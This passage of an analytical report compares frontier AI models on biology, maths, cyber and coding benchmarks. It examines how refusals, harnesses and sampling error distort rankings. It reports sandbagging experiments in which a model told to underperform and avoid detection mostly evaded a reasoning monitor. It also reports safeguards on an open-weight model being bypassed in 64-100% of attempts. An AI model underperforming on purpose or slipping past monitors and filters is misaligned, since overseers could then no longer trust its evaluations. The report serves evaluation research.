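| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 40% | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38% | 25% |
| GPT-5.5 | 29% | 20% |

With the same harness, Opus 5 is about level with Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and xAI's Grok 4.6. It is still ahead of Sol under both scoring rules, but by only five points when refusals are excluded. If success rates vary between evaluations with a standard deviation of 40 points, which seems plausible for tasks this uneven, the 95% interval on each score is plus or minus seven or eight points, so the five-point lead could easily be luck. The table includes only Flash models from Google, so it can't show where Google's strongest model would rank.

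Claude Opus 5 beat OpenAI's Sol on most of another set of data-analysis tests. LatchBio's *How Good is Opus 5 at Biology?* reports that Opus 5 led by 7.3 points at tracking pathogens from genetic data, by 7.6 at finding and interpreting genetic variants, and by 7.0 at early-stage drug research. But Sol scored 38.9% to Opus 5's 25.0% on long tasks in spatial biology, which maps where molecules are in a tissue, and led by two points on short analyses of single cells.

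By October, the leading models had similar scores on Edison Scientific's leaderboard, where agents repeat analyses from published studies and a program compares their results with the originals. Gemini 4 Argon led with 52.3%, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 51.5%, Claude Opus 5.5 with 50.2% and GPT-6 Astra with 49.2%. Differences of one to three points are too small to rank the models without much more data.

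Better tools can also remove most of the differences between models. *Deterministic access to global viral sequence data enables robust agentic scientific discovery* (Luebbert, 2026) tested whether agents could retrieve the right records from a public database of virus genomes. GPT-5.5 answered 91.3% of the queries correctly and Claude Sonnet 4, a much older model, 16.9%. When the agents were told to use a purpose-built search tool, every system scored at least 90.0%. GPT-5.5 still came first, with 99.7%, but its lead over Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 74 points to less than 10.

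The evidence that model rankings reverse between biological knowledge and data analysis is therefore moderate. It shows a difference between model families more clearly than between two particular models. SecureBio ranked Sol only against models it had already tested, so its ranking doesn't establish whether Sol would beat Opus 5 on the VCT. Opus 5's lead over Sol in data analysis is also partly due to the harness.

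Even a reliable ranking on the whole benchmark may not predict which model solves a particular problem. In one of Wang and colleagues' evaluations, an agent had to decide whether to reject a candidate antibody when two kinds of measurement disagreed. The correct decision was to wait for another experiment. Opus 5 failed all eight of its graded attempts, and every Gemini and Grok combination scored zero. GPT-5.6 Luna, the weakest model overall, got it right five times out of six.

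### Agents for laboratory and design work

In two of SecureBio's other tests, models carry out tasks rather than answer knowledge questions. ABC-Bench has three tasks on handling viral DNA, one of which is writing code for a laboratory robot. ABLE has nine tasks in which a model designs proteins with specialised AI tools.

Neither gives OpenAI the consistent lead it has on World-Class Bio. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had perfect scores on ABC-Bench's robot task, and Claude Opus 4.6 had a perfect score on a second task. Models did worse on the third, which has no published method to follow. The pre-release GPT-5.5 matched or beat GPT-5.4 on all three tasks but didn't set a record on any.

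On ABLE, GPT-5.5 scored about level with other frontier models after SecureBio corrected for refusals, but it refused so often that this comparison rests on few attempts. Sol later had the best score on every ABLE task it attempted, but it refused the broader planning steps. The tests closest to real laboratory work are therefore among those where refusals most obscure how models rank.

### How refusals change the ranking

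Let r be the share of attempts that a model refuses and a its accuracy on the rest. Let u be the accuracy it would have had on the attempts it refused. If the model had answered everything, its accuracy would have been

T = (1 − r)a + ru

Testers can measure r and a, but not u. Counting refusals as failures sets u to 0. A refusal-corrected score, which measures accuracy only on the questions a model answered, sets u equal to a. OpenAI also reports a third figure that counts refusals as successes, which sets u to 1 and gives an upper limit.

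These are the results for four combinations in BioSecBench-Function. The last column adds the share of refusals to the share of correct answers:

| Model and harness | Refused | Refusals as failures | Refusals left out | Refusals as successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 17% | 42% | 50% | 59% |
| Grok 4.6, Grok Build | 1% | 44% | 44% | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Pi | 31% | 31% | 45% | 62% |
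| GPT-5.6 Sol, Pi | 35% | 25% | 38% | 60% |

Each way of scoring refusals puts a different model first. Grok 4.6 leads Opus 5 by 44.1% to 42.3% when refusals count as failures, and Opus 5 leads when they are left out. When refusals count as successes, Opus 4.8 leads and Grok comes last because it gets almost no extra credit. The data can't fully settle the order of these four models because the ranges of their possible accuracy overlap.

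Some rankings are still more likely than others. If Opus 5 had passed half of the attempts it refused, which is about its success rate on the others, its accuracy would be 51%. To match that, Sol would have had to pass about 73% of the attempts it refused, nearly twice its rate on the ones it answered. That is possible only if Sol refused mostly tasks that are easy for it.

Models may refuse more often on tasks they do well. Counting refusals as failures lowers the average score by 7 points across all 22 combinations, but on questions about transmissibility, the easiest category in the benchmark, it lowers the score from 64.9% to 38.1%. Leaving out refusals removes many attempts in a category where models usually succeed, so it probably understates how well the models that refuse most could do.

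Leaving out refusals can also inflate a score. Opus 4.8 passed 100% of the transmissibility attempts it answered with Pi, but 58% with Claude Code. According to Wang and colleagues, the model refused tasks with Pi that it attempted and failed with Claude Code. When refusals count as failures, the scores are 38% with Pi and 36% with Claude Code, so nearly all of the 42-point difference came from which tasks the model answered.

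Claude Opus 4, an older model, is an even more extreme case. It refused over 90% of the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, yet it outscored GPT-5.5 on the questions it did answer. Those questions might have been easier than the rest, and a score based on a tenth as many questions has about three times the random error. Opus 4's result is therefore poor evidence that it had more knowledge of dangerous pathogens than GPT-5.5.

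Counting refusals as failures avoids this selection problem because every model is scored on the same questions, but it lowers scores for caution as well as for lack of capability. In BioSecBench-Function, OpenAI combinations refused 31.4% of attempts and Anthropic combinations 24.6%, compared with 3.9% for Google and 0.7% for xAI. All of Anthropic's refusals and nearly all of OpenAI's were blocks by the company's service, where filters can stop a request regardless of what the model would have done. A ranking that counts those blocks as failures therefore partly reflects differences in the companies' filters.

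Grok's low refusal rate on this benchmark doesn't mean that it lacks safeguards. xAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026) reports results from another LatchBio test, which disguises hazardous tasks as ordinary research. Grok 4.6 refused 59.2% of the hazardous tasks and completed 64.8% of the routine ones, and it was the only model to exceed 50% on both measures.

The way refusals are scored can even determine whether a model appears to be better than experts. OpenAI uses an expert threshold of 80% for its set of 60 questions about hands-on knowledge and troubleshooting. It reports that Astra scores 63%, well below the threshold, when refusals count as failures, and 90% when they count as successes. Leaving refusals out would give 86%, also above the threshold, if they all originally scored zero.

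All three rules classify an answer as either a refusal or not, but models can refuse and help in the same answer. On some ABLE tasks, GPT-5.5 said it couldn't help, then suggested an alternative that met part or all of the original request. On one task it said this in every run and still scored above zero. SecureBio's refusal-corrected figures exclude these runs even when the answer was useful, which can discard evidence of capability.

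Refusal rates can also change after a model's release. SecureBio now repeats its refusal test, BioTIER, on a range of models. Its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) shows mostly flat results from October and early November, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of benign questions to 57%. Such a change could raise a model's position in a ranking that counts refusals as failures, even if its knowledge of biology stayed the same.

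One partial solution is to compare models only on tasks that all of them answered, so that refusals no longer affect the scores directly. But the remaining tasks would probably be the more harmless ones, and models could rank differently on those than on the tasks that matter most for biological weapons.

### Why versions without refusals give a cleaner order

The best way to measure capability separately from refusals is to test a version of the model that doesn't refuse. To make one, developers have to remove two main layers of protection, the filters outside the model and the refusal behaviour it learned in training. SecureBio calls a version without either layer "railfree", while OpenAI calls it "helpful-only". Because r is close to zero for such a version, all three scoring rules give nearly the same result.

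Turning off only the filters isn't enough to measure a model's capability. When SecureBio tested Sol this way, it refused one of the ABC-Bench tasks outright, but the railfree version had the highest score of any model so far on that task. Testing the safeguarded version would have put one of the most capable models at the bottom of the ranking on that task.

The record is a weak ranking, however, because other leading models still had their safeguards and also refused the task. The result shows that Sol could do the task without its safeguards, but not that it was more capable than its rivals. To rank the models fairly, the same tester would need comparable versions without refusals from several developers. Developers have good reasons to restrict access to such versions, since they would be especially useful to someone planning an attack.

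Testers also need to know which version they have. An early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra with its filters turned off rarely refused the same kind of task. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. SecureBio says both variants had the same underlying checkpoint, so the difference came from the safeguards, not from new biological knowledge.

A model could also deliberately underperform without refusing to answer. OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught less than 11% of the questions on which it had deliberately underperformed. Because Astra was following instructions, these results aren't evidence that it deliberately underperforms on ordinary biology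 tests. Still, testing a version of a model without refusals measures its true capability only if the model doesn't deliberately underperform.

### Do the scores predict help in a real laboratory?

Even if these tests ranked models clearly, the ranking might not match how much each model would help someone do laboratory work. The best evidence comes from a 2025 trial by the research organisation Active Site, in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks related to recovering a virus from genetic material. Novices with language models did 1.4 times as well as those with only the internet, but the uncertainty interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the result is consistent with the models making no difference or even making novices do worse.

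By then, o3 had beaten 94% of virologists on the VCT. A high score evidently doesn't guarantee that a novice will succeed with the model's help. The result also contrasts with AISI's finding that models greatly improved novices' written protocols. It is easier to help a novice write a feasible plan than carry it out, because carrying it out also requires handling the equipment and noticing when something looks wrong.

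The novices lacked hands-on experience, but the models' advice was also a problem. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) analysed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the advice was often incorrect. Newer models were more accurate. If wrong answers held the novices back, models that score higher on knowledge tests might help novices more. A new trial would be needed to confirm this, since better advice doesn't guarantee better laboratory results.

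A small experiment by SecureBio suggests that some skills carry over from a computer test to a laboratory. An OpenAI model, o4-mini-high, wrote code for a real laboratory robot while a human assistant passed it photographs and error messages, and all three runs succeeded. But the robot did the physical work that novices had to do by hand in the Active Site trial, and SecureBio tested only one model, so the experiment can't show whether models would rank in the same order in practice as they do on ABC-Bench.

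The tests also cover only part of what a biological attack would require. The VCT leaves out the most hazardous material, and BioSecBench-Function includes only tasks with a single answer that a program can check. Neither measures whether someone could obtain the necessary materials or avoid being caught. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) examines the gap between what biosecurity evaluations measure and an estimate of actual risk.

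Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, used item response theory to find which biology tasks still distinguish between models. They found that many no longer do, but that recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that experts think are relevant to real-world risks. A ranking based on those tasks would be more useful than one based on a whole benchmark. To find out whether that ranking predicts how much the models help people in practice, researchers would need to give different models to separate groups of novices and compare the groups' results in the laboratory.

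## Open-weight Chinese models: level in mathematics, behind in cyber

The models compared so far are mostly closed, so people can use them only through services that their developers control. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately. The strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, chiefly DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot AI. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, has given several of these models the same tests as American models.

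In April 2026, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks. Its scores appear here beside those of Claude Opus 4.6, which was about two months older:

| Domain | Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 97% | 92% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 96% | 94% |
| Science | FrontierScience | 74% | 72% |
| Science | GPQA Diamond | 90% | 91% |
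| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 74% | 79% |
| Software | PortBench | 44% | 60% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 46% | 63% |
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32% | 46% |

DeepSeek led on all three mathematics tests but trailed by 14 points on hacking challenges and by 16 on PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which a model rewrites command-line tools in another programming language.

The mathematics leads are very small. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the three tests have 30, 55 and 58 problems, so DeepSeek's combined lead is about three problems out of 143. In that later assessment, CAISI used a mathematics prompt supplied by Z.ai, and scores were 5 to 10% lower without it. A change of prompt can therefore matter as much as the gap between these two models. They are best treated as tied in mathematics, so this isn't strictly a rank reversal.

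The cyber gap is larger, but the evidence for it has a different weakness. DeepSeek attempted only some of the 285 hacking challenges, so CAISI used item response theory (IRT) to predict how it would do on the rest. The prediction could be wrong if DeepSeek is unusually good or bad at a type of challenge that the subset mostly left out. CAISI gives neither the size of the subset nor an error for the resulting score.

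PortBench doesn't have this problem. DeepSeek's standard error there is 5.4 points, and that of Opus 4.8, which scores about the same as Opus 4.6, is about 4. If Opus 4.6's standard error is also about 4, the 16-point gap between it and DeepSeek is 2.4 times the standard error of the difference.

### A clearer reversal, at least against Claude

An earlier evaluation gives a better example. In November 2025, CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, when the mathematics tests still had room at the top:

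| Test | Kimi K2 Thinking | Claude Opus 4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 93.1% | 82.2% | 91.8% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 84.3% | 66.7% | 91.9% |
| CVE-Bench (cyber) | 50.5% | 66.7% | 65.6% |
| Cybench (cyber) | 40.0% | 46.9% | 73.5% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 56.2% | 66.7% | 63.0% |

Kimi beat Opus 4 by about six problems on one mathematics test and five on the other, but lost to it on every cyber and software test. Much of this reversal comes from comparing Kimi with Claude, whose relative weakness has often been mathematics. Against GPT-5, Kimi won one mathematics test, lost the other, and was well behind in cyber.

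DeepSeek V4 Pro shows the same pattern. It didn't beat GPT-5.5 on any of CAISI's nine tests, but the gap ranged from zero on PUMaC, a mathematics test, to 39 points on the hacking challenges. The Chinese models are relatively stronger in mathematics against both American families, but their ranking reverses between the two domains only against Claude.

### How nine tests become "about 8 months"

CAISI combines the results into one score per model, using a simpler form of IRT than the Epoch Capabilities Index. On its published scale, 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten, so a model with score θ completes a task of difficulty δ with probability

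p = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(θ − δ)/400))

DeepSeek scored 800 and Opus 4.6 scored 999, each with an error of just under 30 points. The 199-point gap means that Opus's odds of success on any task are about 3.1 times DeepSeek's. If DeepSeek has a 50% chance of succeeding at a task, Opus has a 76% chance.

The formula gives Opus the same advantage over DeepSeek in every domain, which is clearly wrong for mathematics. If DeepSeek solves a mathematics problem 97% of the time, the formula predicts that Opus would solve it 99% of the time. On OTIS-AIME, DeepSeek scored 97% and Opus scored 92%.

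CAISI converts the score into a lag by comparing it with the scores of older American models. DeepSeek performed about as well as GPT-5, which was about 8 months old. But months are a poor measure of the gap because the frontier doesn't advance at a steady speed. Scores rose from about 800 with GPT-5 to 999 with Opus 4.6 in roughly six months, then to 1,260 with GPT-5.5 about two months later. A Chinese model could stay the same number of months behind while falling much further behind in capability.

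### How the choice of tests sets the figure

CAISI gives each of the five domains equal weight, then divides that weight equally among the benchmarks in the domain. In this form of IRT, two models that attempt the same tasks rank in the order of their weighted average scores. It is therefore easy to see how other choices would change the comparison:

| What counts | Opus 4.6's average lead over DeepSeek |
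|---|---|
| Five domains equally | 7.7 points |
| Nine tests equally | 4.8 points |
| Cyber, software and abstract reasoning only | 13.8 points |
| Mathematics and science only | −1.6 points |

(CAISI's full fit also includes some older benchmarks, so these figures only approximate its calculation.)

The average depends on how difficult the tests are as well as on the mix. Opus scored 92% on OTIS-AIME, so no model could beat it there by more than 8 points. If CAISI had used harder mathematics tests and Opus and DeepSeek had come out 20 points apart, Opus's average lead across the five domains would have been about 4 points if DeepSeek had won the mathematics and about 12 if Opus had.

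Other estimates of the lag are shorter. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, CAISI found V4 Pro about level with models only two months old, though DeepSeek itself conceded a lag of 3 to 6 months in its technical paper, as quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. A Mozilla report put Chinese open-weight models four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

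Readers could reasonably ask whether CAISI picked tests that favour American models. Its announcement of its first DeepSeek evaluation, in September 2025, quoted the US commerce secretary as saying that "American AI dominates". For the V4 Pro evaluation, CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA Diamond score to check that it was running the model properly.

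That is a good answer to the objection that the tests were chosen after the fact. It doesn't show that these five domains, equally weighted, are the right summary of capability, and outsiders can't rerun PortBench while it remains private.

### GLM-5.2 has a shorter lag in cyber than overall

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. CAISI put its overall capability near that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and its cyber capability near that of Opus 4.6, from February 2026. So its lag was about six months overall but only four in cyber, which seems to contradict the pattern in DeepSeek's results. The raw scores look quite different:

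| Test | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 98.6% | 100.0% | 99.5% |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 95.5% | 96.4% | 97.7% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 97.8% | 98.7% | 95.0% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber) | 39.3% | 70.5% | 65.6% |
| ExploitBench (cyber) | 21.4% | 40.7% | 57.2% |
| PortBench (software) | 41.7% | 78.0% | 80.1% |

GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models in mathematics but was far behind them in cyber. Measured in months, its cyber lag was still short because the closed models had gained most of their lead only in April.

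The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar estimate with its own tests. On 70 short cyber tasks, it found GLM-5.2 comparable to Opus 4.6, which is four months older, and DeepSeek V4 Pro comparable to Opus 4.5, which is five months older. The gap was larger on AISI's cyber ranges. On The Last Ones, the simulated 32-step attack, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, a lag of just under seven months, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5.

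AISI puts the open-weight models' cyber lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Only eight of the 70 tasks are at expert level, and AISI cautions that the result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will soon match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made. AISI also thinks its set-up slightly underestimates the open models' abilities, because it didn't try to optimise their performance.

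### Newer models: Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

The evidence on Moonshot's Kimi K3 is thinner. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) bases its overall cyber estimate on ExploitBench alone, which has 41 tasks, all in one piece of browser software. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, though CAISI had given GLM-5.2 21.4% two weeks earlier. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its own choice, the most serious outcome, while the strongest models did so on about 20 of the 41 tasks.

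The two institutes also ran Kimi K3 on The Last Ones, where it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable American models. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. These results support the ranking from ExploitBench, but the assessment included no mathematics tests, so it can't show whether Kimi K3's gap with the American models differs between cyber and mathematics.

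Z.ai's GLM-5.3, announced in August, is a stronger cyber model. It has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all the gains came from further training, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Japan's AI Safety Institute found it more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing exploits, as 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports. Barry ranks it first among open-weight models on Epoch AI's Cyber-ECI, at the level closed models had reached 6 to 7 months earlier. AISI's estimate used different tests, so this result isn't evidence that the gap has grown since then.

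### Why is the gap so uneven?

Chinese models may be behind in cyber because they are worse at long agentic tasks. In Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the model often completed the reconnaissance or an early break-in but never finished a multi-stage scenario. AISI's larger gap on cyber ranges is consistent with this explanation, though a lack of hacking skill could also account for it. In Import AI (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suggests that open-weight models sometimes generalise less well than closed ones.

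However, weakness on agentic tasks doesn't explain all of DeepSeek's results. It trailed Opus 4.6 most on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, where the gap was 17 points. It trailed by only 5 points on SWE-Bench Verified, an agentic test of fixing real software.

Optimisation for public benchmarks fits those two results better. SWE-Bench Verified is public and very widely used, while CAISI ran ARC-AGI-2 on puzzles that aren't public. Within software, DeepSeek's deficit grows from 5 points on the public test to 16 on the private PortBench. GLM-5.2's grows from about 4 to 18 against the same Claude model. These wider gaps don't prove that either company trained for the public test, since the two tests also require different skills. Such optimisation also can't fully explain the cyber deficit, because CAISI's hacking challenges are public too.

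The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Kimi K3 may be weak at exploit development because of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) quotes a White House memorandum saying that distilled models keep up only "on select benchmarks". Lebovic thinks this was true until early 2026 but no longer holds consistently, and gives the cyber skills of the earlier GLM 5.1 as a counterexample.

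The models probably look level in mathematics mainly because of the tests used. All three tests consist of high-school contest problems, and every model in CAISI's July results scored between 95% and 100% on each. Opus 4.6 trailed GPT-5.5 by only 1 to 8 points on CAISI's tests but by 51 points on MathArena's grading of Olympiad proofs, so DeepSeek could also be far behind GPT-5.5 on research mathematics without CAISI's tests showing it. Kimi K2 Thinking's results are the best evidence that the strength in mathematics is more than an effect of saturation, although they come from the same kind of contest.

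GLM-5.3 suggests that the cyber deficit depends at least partly on what a company trains for. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai trained the model specifically for cyber work. But Z.ai's launch post, as quoted in KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*, called the cyber capabilities "emergent", which would make them a by-product of training for coding. KrASIA also reports that GLM-5.3 ranked second to Claude Fable 5 on FrontierSWE, a benchmark of difficult software projects.

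The agentic weakness shrank within two months. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of Irregular's 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Its skill at finding vulnerabilities is harder to judge because, in a separate test with weaknesses planted in open-source code, remembered code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Irregular has seen closed models use remembered code too.

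### Why the gap matters more when nobody can recall the weights

The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users, tighten filters or withdraw the model. AISI points out that an open-weight developer loses these options permanently, since copies can run on private systems and users can remove the model's trained refusals. The lag behind closed models therefore gives defenders limited time to prepare before similar capabilities become available without the same safeguards.

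For that purpose, the relevant lag is the one in cyber. Someone who relied on GLM-5.2's overall lag would have expected to have about six months to fix vulnerable software, but CAISI's cyber estimate implies about four. If a model's overall lag is shorter than its cyber lag, relying on the overall lag would cause needless alarm.

A model's cyber rank at release may also be too low. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 much better at exploit development without building a new base model, and other groups with enough skill and computing power could try the same with any weights they can download. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, found that GLM-5.3 could already turn security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped into working attacks on Firefox, for about $1,000 of computing.

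Safeguards have done little to limit this. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of ten exploit-development tasks. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports tests by Anthropic, a competitor of GLM's developer Z.ai, in which simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Defenders can also run these models themselves, without sending confidential code to an outside company.

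The time for testing before release can be very short. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it worked with security partners. UK AISI and CAISI published their Kimi K3 assessment four days before the deadline Moonshot had planned for releasing the weights, and Moonshot's hosting of the model had limited which tests they could run. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms that Moonshot later released the weights.

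## Telling a real reversal from a measurement artefact

Many of the gaps in these comparisons are only a few points. Sampling error, the harness, the effort setting or the choice of tasks could produce a gap of that size between two equally capable models, so a claimed reversal is convincing only if none of the four explains it. Sampling error is the first to check because doing so takes little more than the published scores.

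### Sampling error

A reversal means that one model leads in one domain and the other leads in a second, so it can't be more certain than the less certain of the two leads. Suppose model A leads in mathematics with probability 0.90 and model B leads in software with probability 0.85. If the errors in the two domains are independent, the probability of a reversal is 0.90 × 0.85, or about 0.77. Without independence, it could be anywhere from 0.75 to 0.85. Being 95% sure of a reversal requires being about 97.5% sure of each lead.

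Fisher's exact test is a suitable check for counts of successes, such as completed runs on a cyber range. It assumes that the two models are equally able, keeps the total number of successes fixed, and gives the probability, called the p-value, of a split at least as unlikely as the observed one. Researchers usually want a p-value below 0.05 before they treat a difference as real.

In AISI's first comparison on The Last Ones, Claude Mythos Preview completed 3 of 10 runs and GPT-5.5 completed 2. With five successes in total, 3–2 and 2–3 are the two likeliest splits. Every possible result is at least as unlikely as the observed one, so p is 1.0 and the runs give no reason to prefer either model. Mythos Preview's newer checkpoint completed 6 runs, and AISI later gave GPT-5.5 a count of 3, but even those differences are inconclusive:

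| Completed runs, out of 10 each | p-value |
|---|---|
| 3 against 2 | 1.0 |
| 6 against 3 | 0.37 |
| 6 against 2 | 0.17 |
| 8 against 2 | 0.02 |

A high p-value doesn't show that two models are equal. If their true success rates were 60% and 20%, ten runs of each model would give a p-value below 0.05 only about a quarter of the time. If twenty runs of each model matched those rates exactly, with 12 and 4 successes, the p-value would be 0.02.

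Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported the 3–2 result together with GPT-5.5's higher score on capture-the-flag tasks. The capture-the-flag scores probably represent 75 and 72 successes out of 105, which gives a p-value of about 0.76. Neither that difference nor the 3–2 result is statistically significant, so together they don't establish a reversal within cyber.

The same reasoning applies to a 3-point gap on the ECI, such as Claude Fable 5.1's lead over GPT-6 Astra in software engineering. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154.0, with a 90% interval from 151.5 to 158.4. If two models had independent errors of that size, the one that scored 3 points higher would have about an 85% chance of truly being ahead. With errors as small as those for OpenAI's o1, the chance would be 99%. For software scores, 85% is probably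 closer, because their intervals are usually wider. The reversal would then be only about 85% likely to be real, even if Astra's lead in mathematics were certain.

A false reversal is much more likely if someone looks at many tests and picks two that disagree. If two equally able models take ten independent tests, there is a 99.8% chance that each model leads on at least one. Requiring each lead to be statistically significant at the 5% level helps, but the chance of finding significant leads in both directions is still about 5% with ten tests and 15% with twenty.

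### Rank intervals for the leading models

A rank interval is the range of positions a model could plausibly hold, given the error in the scores. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimated such intervals for 14 benchmarks by drawing random samples of the tasks and re-ranking the models on each one. On SWE-bench Verified, which had 500 tasks and 173 entries in February 2026, two entries tied for first with 79.2%. Each came first in about 30% of the samples, and the third-placed entry did so in 26%. The two leaders' 80% intervals ran from first to sixth place, and 13 entries shared the top tier. Several entries shared the top tier in 12 of the 14 benchmarks.

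The top score on a leaderboard also tends to be too high, because the model in first place has often had good luck. Xu and colleagues put this excess at 0.9 points for the SWE-bench Verified leaders. The record on that benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points. Comparing the winner in one domain with the winner in another therefore uses two inflated scores, which makes both models look more specialised than they are.

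Huang and Gu (2026), in *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference*, found even less certainty about which models rank highest. They estimated three abilities for 5,055 models from their answers to 858 questions, then gave rank intervals for the five highest-scoring models on each ability. Every interval included first place, and many covered dozens or hundreds of positions. The intervals are wide partly because they have to hold for all 5,055 models at once, so a comparison between two models chosen in advance would be more precise. The models came from an older public leaderboard, so the result isn't direct evidence about today's frontier models.

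The intervals also depend on what counts as an independent observation. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, compared 15 models on 57 subjects of MMLU. When they treated every answer as a separate observation, the models separated clearly. When they treated the subjects as a sample from a wider range, some ranks overlapped. The order of the models varied more between subjects than between prompt wordings, which suggests that phrasing alone doesn't explain the differences between subjects.

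Their results for single subjects show a common way to mistake a tie for a reversal. The models fell into distinct groups in clinical knowledge, but nearly all of them were statistically equivalent in virology. A ranking by raw score would still put one model first in virology, and if a different model led in clinical knowledge, the tie would look like a reversal.

The method for calculating the intervals can fail too. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) reports simulations in which some models were equally able. Intervals from ordinary resampling contained the true ranks only 66% of the time, compared with 98% for intervals built from pairwise tests. Xu and colleagues try to avoid this problem by resampling fewer tasks than the benchmark contains.

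### The harness

Two models that run in different software may differ because of the software. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 with two harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

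OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) uses the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to explain why the harness makes such a difference. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old moves instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

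A suitable harness can help a rival model just as much. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with it and 30.16% without it. Astra is therefore about 32 points ahead of Opus 5 under standard conditions, but the two are level when each has a harness that suits it, though those two scores may come from different sets of games. Comparing Opus 5 in the Strands harness with Astra in the standard one would put Opus 5 ahead by 37 points.

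Artificial Analysis's Coding Agent Index tests models inside coding products, often the developer's own. Fable 5.1 runs in Anthropic's Claude Code and Astra in OpenAI's Codex. The *Coding Agent Index Methodology* describes each row as "an agent variant, not a model", so the index ranks products. In some products, a second model finishes the task when safety filters block the first, and Fable 5.1's score includes tasks finished this way.

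According to OODA Loop's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks*, Fable 5.1 led the index by 70 to 67 when Astra launched. OpenAI's launch table had them almost level, at 67.2 and 67.0. Within a week, Artificial Analysis had moved to a new version of the index with harder terminal tasks, on which the two models tied at 62 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The 3-point lead disappeared when the tests changed, and it would have been weak evidence about the underlying models anyway.

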